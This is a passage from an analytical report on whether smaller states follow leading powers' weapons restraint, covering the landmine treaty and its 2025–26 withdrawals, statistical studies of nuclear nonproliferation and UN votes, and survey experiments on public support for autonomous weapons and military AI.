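Rutherford credits the campaigners with first using casualty statistics and survivors' stories to get governments and the public to notice mines. He says they then shifted the debate from whether mines were useful to whether their effects on civilians were out of proportion to that usefulness. He contrasts the mine ban with the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, which major powers typically initiated.

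He also considers the realist alternative, that states signed or refused according to their security interests. He thinks realism can explain who signed but not how a ban got on the agenda. That is a large concession, because if interests explain the signatures, campaigners may have mostly recruited states that were willing to do without mines once asked.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price gave campaigners a bigger role, arguing that they taught governments what their interests were. They linked mines to older rules that soldiers already accepted, above all the rule against attacking civilians indiscriminately. They also shifted the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep mines, which now had to show that they needed them. Armies had rarely had to make that case before, and several made it badly. On this account, the great powers no longer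 decided alone which weapons were legitimate.

Price wrote before the treaty took effect, whereas Adam Bower had almost two decades of evidence for *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). Bower argues that a treaty the strongest states reject can still change what governments regard as normal, because it draws on the standing of international law in general. Members start to act on the new rule and criticise those who break it, and outsiders end up explaining their conduct by a standard they never accepted. In his view, great powers do not have a veto over new norms, though their absence leaves gaps in what the treaty covers.

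States outside the treaty may instead have stopped using mines because mines had become less useful to them. A rich army on the offensive has little need for a weapon that also obstructs its own advance. If the military need returns, governments that stopped for this reason should start using mines again, while those that had accepted the norm should hesitate.

### What the outsiders gave up

The American record fits Bower's argument fairly well until 2024. The United States last laid antipersonnel mines in significant numbers in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and used only one after that, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Stimson Center. The United States had made none since 1997 but still held just over 3 million in 2014, as Just Security reported. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

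American policy was much less steady than American practice:

| Year | President | Position on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Aims to join the treaty by 2006 if alternatives are ready |
| 2004 | G. W. Bush | Drops that aim; will give up mines that do not self-destruct |
| 2014 | Obama | No production, and no use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
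| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limits of 2014 |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine as an exception |
| 2025 | Trump | Removes the geographic limits again |

In a memo of 2 December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the Biden rules and let regional commanders decide when to use mines. The interim policy from the renamed Department of War (2025) still bans mines that stay live indefinitely. Any mine that American forces lay must be able to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that disables it. The Stimson Center doubts that these limits make much difference to civilians, because the mines in stock are nearly 30 years old and nobody knows how often the self-destruct mechanism will fail.

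In March 2026, photographs showed American anti-tank mines scattered across a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this appeared to be the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The treaty would not have forbidden these mines, but the system that drops them can also scatter antipersonnel mines, and the Pentagon tried to protect such mixed systems at Oslo. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether American forces had scattered antipersonnel mines as well.

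Other states outside the ban held back less, or only in some respects. Rutherford notes that Russia used mines in Chechnya, Dagestan and Georgia while most professional armies were using fewer. Russia has since laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine. Myanmar's army has used them throughout the country's civil war. *Understanding Landmines*, by the American Quaker lobby group FCNL, lists India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as active producers. States outside the ban have shown the most restraint on exports, which is also the limit that requires them to give up the least.

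Smaller states do not seem to have followed the swings in American policy. India, Israel and South Korea did not join the treaty after the United States limited its use of mines in 2014, and no member left when Trump lifted those limits in 2020. Biden's decision in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with mines is a more plausible influence. The Stimson Center had warned that the transfer would give other states impunity to use mines, and within five months five of Russia's neighbours had said that they should or would leave the treaty. But the threat from Russia was a far more obvious reason for them to leave. Hegseth's later memo cannot have influenced them, because all five had filed to withdraw by August 2025.

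### Rivals inside and outside the treaty

India and Pakistan both say they need mines to defend a long border. By 1999 both had accepted the CCW's weaker rules, which require mines to be detectable and minefields to be marked. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the two armies mobilised and mined large stretches of the frontier. India alone laid perhaps two million mines, many on farmland, and spent years removing them. No war followed, but the mines killed and maimed soldiers and villagers.

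India and Pakistan had jointly renounced chemical weapons a decade earlier, but both armies still planned to use mines to stop an invasion. Neither could replace mines with a nuclear threat when facing only a few infantry battalions.

South Korea makes a similar argument about North Korea, whose army is close to Seoul. It had destroyed its chemical weapons even though North Korea had them too, relying on American power to deter a gas attack. But the United States encouraged it to keep its mines. Successive American governments, including the two that restricted mines most, made an exception for the Korean peninsula. The Stimson Center points out that the mines there now belong to South Korean forces, so they do not prevent the United States from joining the treaty.

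The two Koreas briefly limited mines by themselves. Under a 2018 military agreement, their soldiers cleared mines from parts of the demilitarised zone. The agreement collapsed in 2023, and North Korean troops have since laid new mines near the border.

In the Middle East, Israel, Egypt and Syria have all stayed out of the ban. Israel says it still needs mines along its borders, though it has stopped making and exporting them. Jordan joined in 1998, four years after its peace treaty with Israel, and later cleared the minefields along their border. Lebanon has joined since December 2025, which is an exception to the pattern because Israel remains outside and the two countries are still enemies. But Lebanon gave up little by joining, since it has never relied much on mines for its own defence, and it has suffered greatly from mines that others laid.

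Unlike most rivals, Greece and Türkiye joined the treaty together. They had come close to war in 1996 and held more than four million mines between them. Their foreign ministers agreed on the plan in 2001, and the two governments submitted their papers at the UN on the same day in September 2003, so neither had to trust the other to follow. Both missed the deadline for destroying their stocks, but they did give up a weapon that each had kept with the other in mind. The United States and Russia were outside the treaty throughout, so Greece and Türkiye were not following their example.

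### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The first withdrawal was from a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets. Many of these bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines. Smaller states wrote the convention in much the same way as the Ottawa treaty, and the United States, Russia and China again refused to join. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect in March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, but it wanted to be free to acquire them because Russia was using them in Ukraine.

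Later that month the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty as well, and Finland's government followed in April. A withdrawal takes effect after six months. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. These were the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

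Ukraine could not withdraw, because a member at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this at their December meeting because the treaty contains no right to suspend. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage. Ukraine has received and used mines while legally bound not to.

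The members criticised the five departures more gently. Their final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The European Union did not condemn its own members, which angered Amnesty International (*The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*). Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that social pressure holds a norm together, but the departing states faced little of it.

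Of the governments that left the treaty, Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines, and Estonia and Latvia intend to acquire stocks. Poland had made none since the Cold War. It now wants them for East Shield, a belt of fortifications facing Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and may export some to Ukraine, Erling and Florkiewicz reported. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said on the eve of the exit that Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Manila Bulletin's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026)).

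By July the Polish army was consulting manufacturers about deliveries of millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026). One of the Polish companies involved, Belma, is state-owned. In late November Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Finland was also planning to produce millions of mines.

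### Landmine Monitor 2026

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, publishes the annual report *Landmine Monitor*. The edition of 24 November 2026 counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) notes that this was 10 per cent more than the year before and the highest total since 2020. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602.

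These totals are a poor measure of whether governments are respecting the ban. Many of Syria's victims, for example, were people returning home after Assad's fall to land that the war had left full of explosives. New use is better evidence, and the report found that Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had laid antipersonnel mines, as had armed groups in a dozen countries, including India and Pakistan (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). There was also evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, two treaty members that fought each other in 2025, but the report did not establish who laid them.

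Of the five governments the report named, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty. The treaty now has 162 members, down from 166 a year earlier, because five countries left and Lebanon joined. According to the report, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia.

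### Russia's absence and Russia's invasion

One reading of the withdrawals is that the treaty was bound to fail near Russia as long as Russia stayed out. The five states that withdrew all border Russia, and all gave the threat from it as their reason. No state elsewhere has withdrawn. On this view, a treaty written by smaller states will hold only where no leading power outside it threatens them.

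Russia's absence from the treaty cannot fully explain why these five neighbours left, because they had all joined without it. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, when Russia had already used mines in several wars. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines, Finland after it joined and Poland mostly before. The five left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and its neighbours began to plan seriously for a land war.

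Russian membership of the treaty would probably have done little by itself to keep the states that left, though they might have stayed if it had come with a general easing of the threat. Poland wants mines to slow down Russian soldiers, and it would want them even if Russia had no mines. The promise of restraint in return helped India and Pakistan to give up gas, but it matters much less for a weapon that a weaker defender uses against a stronger attacker. Poland is preparing to mine its border with Belarus even though Belarus is a member of the treaty.

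The other reading rests on the 161 members that stayed. The withdrawals have not spread, and the treaty is still attracting new members, which would not happen if the norm had collapsed. But most of the 161 are in no danger of invasion, so they lose nothing by staying. The few members that might soon need mines are a better test of the norm, and of these, five have left and Ukraine has broken its obligations.

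Norway is the clearest counterexample. It borders Russia and belongs to NATO but has stayed in the treaty. Its land border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, in the thinly populated far north, whereas Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway also hosted the 1997 negotiations and would find it embarrassing to leave. Both facts probably help explain why it stayed, but one country is not enough to separate their effects.

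## Statistical studies and survey experiments on following leading powers

Case histories can show why South Korea or Egypt acted as it did, but not how often states respond to a leading power's restraint. Political scientists have studied this by counting weapons programmes, votes and ratifications across many countries, and by surveying the public about what it would support. Much of the statistical work is about nuclear weapons, where the debate over whether other states follow has gone on longest.

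### The linkage hypothesis

Supporters of nuclear disarmament often argue that when nuclear-armed states reduce their arsenals, other states give more support to nonproliferation. Researchers call this the linkage hypothesis. Most states have no warheads to cut, so they would reciprocate by not acquiring nuclear weapons, accepting stricter inspections or voting for sanctions on a state that cheats.

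Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and any of three things other states did. He looked at whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear assistance (help with the hardest steps, such as enriching uranium) to states without the bomb, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. The result held when he measured the arsenal differently or used only part of the data. He thinks other security, economic and political factors drive these decisions, and that American nuclear policy has little effect on them.

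This is the most direct statistical evidence against the idea that other states respond to warhead cuts, but the data are limited. The American arsenal is the same size for every state in a given year, so the comparison is effectively between 67 years. Much else changed over those years, including the end of the Cold War. Few states have ever started a nuclear weapons programme, so a modest effect would be easy to miss.

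A smaller arsenal is also not always a sign of restraint. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank for two decades. Few governments would have seen this as disarmament, since it happened largely because the United States was retiring old weapons while deploying more accurate ones.

Jeffrey Knopf, a specialist in nonproliferation, made a similar point before Kroenig's article appeared. His *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) sorts the arguments for and against linkage into five groups, based on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. A state might feel safer if a nuclear-armed enemy disarmed, for example, or it might bargain harder within the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if the nuclear powers had not met their own obligations under it. Each group also contains arguments against linkage. For instance, a government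 worried only about a neighbour without nuclear weapons has no security reason to care how many warheads the United States holds.

Knopf's Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct linkage, in which a nuclear power's policy prompts another state to seek the bomb, from indirect linkage, in which states with no interest in a bomb resent the nuclear powers' broken promises and refuse to help enforce the rules, making it easier for others to get one. Knopf thinks this sense of unfairness is the strongest reason to expect a link. Kroenig's measure of Security Council votes captures a little of this indirect effect, but only 15 states sit on the council at a time, and five of them are the recognised nuclear powers.

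According to Knopf, states without nuclear weapons pay less attention to warhead totals than to whether the nuclear powers seem to intend to keep their weapons permanently. Members of the NPT agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament at their 2000 conference, and Knopf thought that American ratification of the nuclear test ban would be an especially strong signal. If he is right, Kroenig measured the wrong thing. Believers in linkage could misuse this reply, since they can always say that the nuclear powers took the wrong steps. But the thirteen steps were agreed in advance, so a researcher could record when each power carried out each one and check whether other states' behaviour changed afterwards.

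Knopf also argues that because no single argument against linkage applies everywhere, some linkage probably exists, but that does not quite follow. His example is India, whose elites often cite China's bomb as a reason for their own. This shows that a nuclear power's arsenal can matter to a neighbour, but not that India would have given up its weapons if China had reduced its stock. If India had done so, it would more likely have been because it faced a smaller threat than because it admired China's example.

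Christopher Ford, who had worked on nonproliferation in the George W. Bush administration, told a Washington conference in April 2013 that four years of President Obama's support for disarmament had not brought the promised gains (Ford 2013, *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*). Sanctions on Iran and North Korea had become tougher, but he attributed this to those countries' own provocations, such as secret facilities and nuclear tests. Developing countries had not changed their positions. A few months before the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement had unanimously endorsed Iran's broad reading of the right to nuclear technology.

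Defenders of Obama's policy pointed to the better atmosphere at the 2010 NPT conference, where states agreed on a final document. Ford replied that even Harald Müller, a German scholar who made this argument, had credited the agreement to American concessions on the Middle East. The document also left out Iran's enrichment of uranium, perhaps to protect that atmosphere. If Müller is right about the concessions, the agreement came from bargaining, and we can learn little from it about the effect of restraint.

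Ford also noted that the United States had cut its nuclear forces by more than three-quarters since the Cold War, while India and Pakistan became nuclear-armed rivals and North Korea built a bomb. He acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation. The comparison has no control group, and more states might have sought the bomb without the cuts. Obama's policy also did not meet Knopf's standard, because the Senate never ratified the test ban. However, Ford's point about developing countries is harder to dismiss, because the policy was meant above all to win their support.

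Some critics fear the opposite effect, that American cuts weaken the protection of allies and drive them to seek their own weapons. The history of West Germany makes this plausible. But Knopf, who led a project on security guarantees and similar assurances, found that the states receiving them tend to judge them by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and the channels for consultation, rather than by the size of the arsenal. He concluded that cuts need not frighten allies if Washington consults them, and that the cuts' benefit for nonproliferation would probably be "modest".

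Kroenig and Knopf disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither offers evidence that smaller American arsenals have reduced the number of states seeking the bomb. Knopf thinks the most likely effect is on whether states that were never going to build one will support inspections and sanctions, but nobody has measured this well.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked

Researchers have more often studied a separate question, the effect of the NPT itself. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied 13 earlier statistical studies. In six, treaty membership was associated with less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or showed no significant relationship.

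The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because states choose whether to join. As sceptics say, many members never wanted a bomb, so the treaty does not explain their restraint. But it does restrain governments that wanted a bomb and signed under pressure from allies, and those whose new leaders regret that their country signed but do not want to alert the world by expelling the inspectors. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart, because all these governments will say they never wanted a bomb.

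Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to avoid this problem in 2016 by estimating how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in each year. They then compared members with matched non-members that had similar estimates and were alike in other measured ways. They estimated that the probability of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, about a sixth as high.

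That is a large difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that any hidden factor would have to be powerful to reverse it. CSIS regards their study as the best statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the matter. States hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so researchers are least able to measure the variable that matters most. Secret programmes are also hard to date, and with so few countries, redating one or two can change the result. The ideal test would assign treaty membership at random or rerun history without the treaty. CSIS calls this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term borrowed from econometrics.

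Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their finding is not evidence that states follow a leading power's example, because the treaty required so little of the superpowers. Inspections, penalties for cheating, or the other members' promises could each explain the lower figure.

Studies of which states joined are more relevant, and they suggest that alliances matter. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, summarises earlier research in which states allied with the United States or the Soviet Union were more likely to ratify the NPT, while some studies found that states involved in military disputes were less likely to. Coe and Vaynman's collusion theory predicts the first pattern, and their article is among the studies Karlas cites. The pattern also fits a more benign explanation, that allies already had protection and so had less need for a bomb.

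### Votes at the United Nations

Treaty membership is a crude measure, because a state either joins or does not, and parliaments can delay ratification for years. The UN General Assembly votes on dozens of arms control resolutions every year. The resolutions are not binding, so states can use their votes to express the preferences they want others to think they hold, and perhaps their real ones.

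Risse (2022) turned these votes into a score for each state in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*. He and an assistant read 1,178 resolutions the assembly adopted between 1994 and 2017 and judged whether each strengthened or weakened arms control. About three-quarters clearly strengthened it. For those, a yes vote scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. Risse reversed the scores for the few resolutions that weakened arms control, used adjusted scores for ambiguous ones, and left out about a tenth that were mainly about something else.

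States vote yes so often that the average score was 0.939. Japan had the highest average, at 0.980, and the United States had by far the lowest, at 0.808. States that diplomats would consider quite far apart can therefore differ by only one or two hundredths.

Risse studied how threats affect support for arms control. The strategist Colin Gray had argued that threatened states always reject limits, so arms control is possible only when nobody needs it. Risse expected a smaller effect because a treaty also restricts the enemy. He counted a state as threatened if it had a rival, meaning another state with which it had a serious military relationship and a real possibility of war.

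*External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2024) found that, on average, states with rivals voted no differently from other states. Risse suggests that either threats do not matter or the disadvantage of limiting oneself cancels out the benefit of limiting the rival. He also checked that the data could reveal an effect as small as one vote in a hundred, which makes the null result more informative than a simple failure to find an effect.

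Risse's result depended on who the rival was. He counts seven major powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The last four are smaller states under the definition used for military AI. In his main model, which covers 159,423 votes by 169 countries, states outside the seven scored 0.010 lower if they had a major power as a rival. He found no such effect among the seven themselves, though an estimate from so few countries is uncertain.

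A vote that moves one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, lowers the score by 0.5. A difference of 0.010 is therefore two votes in every hundred moved by one step, or about one vote a year. The same model puts that in proportion:

| Characteristic of the state | Difference in score | Votes in 100 moved one step |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the seven, with a major power as rival | −0.010 | 2 |
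| Member of NATO | −0.014 | 3 |
| Has nuclear weapons | −0.069 | 14 |

Rivalry with a major power is thus less strongly associated with a state's votes than NATO membership is, and much less strongly than having nuclear weapons. The difference is still meaningful in a body where most states agree on most things. A difference half that size would move a country down five or six places in Risse's ranking.

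According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Risse's explanation is that major powers can shape agreements so that the limits fall mostly on others. A weaker rival would then give up more than it gained. He also found that major powers whose rivals were weaker states supported arms control more than other major powers did, which fits this explanation. But the difference between major powers and other states was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. A small state that fears the United States or Russia may also vote against resolutions because of who sponsors them.

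If the explanation is right, agreements that the leading powers draw up between themselves and then offer to other states are less likely to be accepted. States that plan against one of those powers, as India does against China and Iran does against the United States, would have the most reason to distrust the terms. A limit that clearly required the leading powers to give something up should arouse less suspicion, but Risse did not test this because he measured rivalry rather than restraint.

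His scores allow a rough check on whether other states follow American policy. The United States averaged 0.843 under Presidents Clinton and Obama but only 0.742 under George W. Bush, a drop equivalent to shifting about 20 of every 100 votes by one step. The average for all states rose slightly over the whole period, mainly because the assembly passed more uncontroversial resolutions. If many states had followed the United States, the world average should have dipped visibly in the Bush years. This comparison does not support the idea that others follow, though it covers only trends, and the resolutions changed from year to year.

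States also had their own reasons to support limits. Risse found that states fighting civil wars were slightly more favourable to limits on conventional weapons, and he read 446 of their speeches to find out why. In 122, speakers referred to their own wars when explaining their position, and nearly all of these speeches mentioned a benefit of arms control. Sudan, for instance, cited terrorist groups' use of landmines as a reason to support the mine ban, which a researcher would miss by counting Sudan as following another state's lead.

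### Joining after others

Treaty data come closest to showing diffusion when they reveal which states join soon after which others. Karlas studied three treaties on inhumane conventional weapons: the CCW of 1980, the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. He used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate what made states ratify sooner or later.

Karlas argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, tend to join a treaty, while an insecure environment delays or prevents joining. The strength of these effects depends on how much security the treaty requires a state to give up. He started from a gap in explanations based on norms. Campaigners and sympathetic governments spread the same message worldwide, so their efforts alone cannot explain why some states joined quickly and others never did.

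The regional effect could reflect diffusion, since a state may copy its neighbours or feel safer once they have given up a weapon. It could also arise without diffusion if neighbours resemble one another, as members of the European Union do, and reach the same decision separately. The effect of insecurity is easier to interpret, and the exit of five of Russia's neighbours from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, after the study, is consistent with it.

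Leading powers stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties, so nobody could observe how other states would have responded if those powers had joined. Karlas's findings do suggest that a state's region matters to its decision about joining, which is consistent with the histories of Argentina and Brazil and of Greece and Türkiye.

Risse describes a study of the landmine treaty by Kristian Gleditsch and others that tested whether states were influenced by how many others had joined. It found that states were more committed to the ban the more others had signed, and less committed if they had used mines before. The first finding is what a threshold model predicts. However, the number of signatories and public awareness of mines both kept rising in those years, so their effects are difficult to separate.

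*Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (Campbell, Marrs and colleagues, 2019) is a more ambitious attempt to measure who influences whom, using ratifications of environmental treaties from 1972 to 2000. Its model identifies pairs of countries in which one tends to ratify within three years of the other, across many treaties, after controlling for factors such as wealth and democracy. If Norway regularly ratifies soon after Iceland, for example, the model estimates that Iceland has a positive influence on Norway. The influence is negative if one country's ratification tends to make the other's less likely.

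The researchers then used the model to estimate what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 fell from 85 per cent to about 40 per cent. Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay also became less likely to join. The model showed no significant direct tie between these three countries and the United States, but US influence reached them through other countries. Skyler Cranmer, one of the researchers, concluded that "superpowers can influence each other even if they're rivals", according to Grabmeier (2019), in *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification*.

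Taken at face value, this is the best statistical support for the weak form of the claim that smaller states follow. But Campbell and colleagues warn that their results are correlational. The replay gives their model's prediction, which may differ from what Russia would have done. Some of the strongest ties are also hard to believe, such as a positive influence of Cape Verde on Botswana, which the researchers attribute to Cape Verde's exposure to climate change, and a negative influence of Kuwait on Tajikistan. With so many possible pairs of countries, some will match by chance. The model fits the ratifications it was built on far better than a standard model does, but the researchers claim only that it predicts later ratifications at least as well.

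Their general pattern also gives less support than the Russian example to the idea that countries follow leading powers. Positive influence ran mostly between countries with economies of similar size, and few countries influenced many others, which resembles learning from peers more than following a leader.

Another finding by Campbell and colleagues contradicts Karlas less than it seems to. They report that states are less likely to ratify when others on their continent have done so, but their analysis shows only that negative ties, which are uncommon, more often link countries on the same continent. Their estimate for the total number of ratifications in a state's region is slightly positive, though not statistically significant.

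Weapons also differ from pollution in that a country that gives up a weapon may be attacked by one that has not. A country that stays out of a climate treaty can benefit from other countries' cuts and has no reason to fear the countries that made them. Russia could ratify the climate convention in the 1990s while giving up almost nothing, because its industry and emissions had already collapsed. The parallel with climate treaties therefore fits best for agreements that require little of their signatories, such as a declaration on responsible military AI, and worst for a ban on something that an army wants.

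### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Most survey experiments on military AI have asked Americans about autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that a majority of Americans opposed them. Michael Horowitz repeated a version of the question and found that support was higher among respondents who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that the public conscience rejects such weapons. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but respondents who weren't given the added information answered much as Carpenter's had.

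Carpenter criticised the design in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), partly because the added information favoured the weapons. Horowitz answered that her own survey had already shown that people opposed them, so he wanted to see whether anything would weaken that opposition. He suspected that telling people the weapons worked badly would have increased it. That is a fair defence of an experiment on how firm opinion is, but it means his results show what increases support for the weapons rather than for restraint.

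Horowitz later said in a lecture that Americans largely dropped their moral objections to autonomous weapons when they learned that adversaries were already developing and deploying them, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

A 2025 Gallup poll found a similar pattern. In it, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defence officials describe competition with China in similar terms. The poll did not randomly assign people to different versions of the question, as an experiment would, and respondents may have taken the second question as a hint to change their answer. Still,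 if the figures are right, at least 14 per cent of Americans support building these weapons only if others do so first.

Those people are like the players in the stag hunt, who would rather hold back but will not do so alone. Reassurance that the other side is also holding back might keep them in favour of restraint. The 39 per cent who support the weapons without being told about foreign ones are harder to classify. Some would presumably want the weapons in any case. Others may have assumed that China was already building them and would change their minds if they learned that it had stopped.

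DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons and international cooperation on the risks. People who saw more competition from other countries were more likely to support the weapons, as were those who favoured AI in general, military strength or American dominance. This part of the study is correlational, so perceived competition may be a reason people support the weapons or something supporters cite to defend them.

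### Opinion outside the United States

Europeans show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in early 2026 about six military uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images to a defensive system that finds and destroys enemy units by itself. The defensive system was the least popular use in every country. In Germany, for example, it scored 4.15 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 5.33 for studying satellite images.

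In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were only slightly more supportive of military AI. The researchers found no similar association with distrust of China, even in Taiwan. General opinions about AI mattered far more. People who thought it would benefit society were much more likely to accept its military use. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in individual support.

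Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of military AI, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. One explanation they suggest is that people who consider AI dangerous do not want their own country to be without it if others have it. If so, warnings about AI could increase demand for it unless people also had reason to believe that other countries would hold back. The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot confirm this explanation. It also left out active war zones and several states central to military AI.

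Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran one of the few experiments on autonomous weapons to survey people outside the United States, in Brazil, Germany and China, as well as Americans. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the researchers varied the risk that a weapon would attack the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries reacted to the risk in similar ways, while the kind of enemy made no significant difference. The experiment included two smaller states, Brazil and Germany, but the researchers did not tell respondents there anything about what a leading power had done.

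### Who can change people's minds

Two other experiments tested whether political leaders can change public opinion on arms control, which is one way a leading power's example could have an effect abroad. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2025), in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*, began with a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They argue that most people know little about arms control and judge treaties by simple rules of thumb. If so, experts and politicians should be able to change people's views by appealing to those rules. Researchers call such messages elite cues.

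They then tested elite cues in an experiment in the United States and Britain, but not in France, Germany or Poland, which took part in the survey. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, they argue that public opinion on arms control is elastic and open to such influence. A president's announcement could therefore win over people in other countries. But a speech differs from an act of restraint, and a British voter may listen to an American president for reasons that a Pakistani voter does not share.

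The same group had found strong support for agreements between leading powers. In Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), almost 90 per cent of respondents across five countries approved of the idea of a new arms control deal with China. More than a third in every country thought the best argument against it was that China would probably cheat. It is easy for people in other countries to approve of a deal that limits China, and their approval does not show whether they would accept limits at home.

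In *Antinormative messaging group cues and nuclear ban treaty*, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and a colleague studied the opposite case, in which a leading power rejects a norm. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright. Smaller states wrote it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The researchers showed 1,219 Americans criticism of the treaty from their own government, or information about what other people thought of it. Both could reduce support for the treaty, and the government's detailed objections on security and institutional grounds reduced it most. But none of the messages changed respondents' underlying opposition to nuclear arms much.

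So a government can turn its citizens against a particular agreement without making them approve of the weapon. But the respondents were Americans hearing from the US government. Kazakhs or Austrians, whose governments support the treaty, might react differently or not at all.

### What no experiment has tested

No published experiment seems to have told people in a smaller state that a leading power had limited its military AI and then measured whether they wanted their own country to do the same. The American experiments on foreign competition vary whether other countries build the weapons, not whether they hold back, and their respondents are citizens of a leading power. The experiment in Brazil and Germany had respondents outside the leading powers, but it did not vary whether a leading power showed restraint.

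Foreign restraint may not reduce support for building weapons, even though the American results show that foreign weapons increase it. News that an enemy is arming is alarming and easy to believe, whereas news that it has stopped raises suspicions of cheating, which more than a third of respondents had about China.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers in Pakistan, for example, could randomly divide respondents into four groups. One would read only a description of an autonomous weapon. Another would also read that the United States and China had stopped deploying it, a third that India had, and the last that all three had. If the leading powers' example matters by itself, the second group should support the weapon less than the first. If people care mainly about their rival, only the groups that read about India should answer differently from the first. Comparing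 the third and fourth groups would show whether the leading powers' restraint has any further effect once India has held back.

The main weakness would be the respondents, as in most such experiments. A voter reading a paragraph on a screen may react very differently from an officer with access to intelligence on India. Members of the British parliament have taken part in experiments on nuclear threats, so surveying legislators is possible, but serving officers in a state with a secretive weapons programme would be much harder to reach.

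## Whether the earlier cases apply to AI

There has been no experiment on restraint in military AI, so the history of other weapons has to serve as a guide. It is a good guide only if AI resembles nuclear weapons, gas or landmines in the ways that determined whether limits on them held.

### When limits on weapons hold

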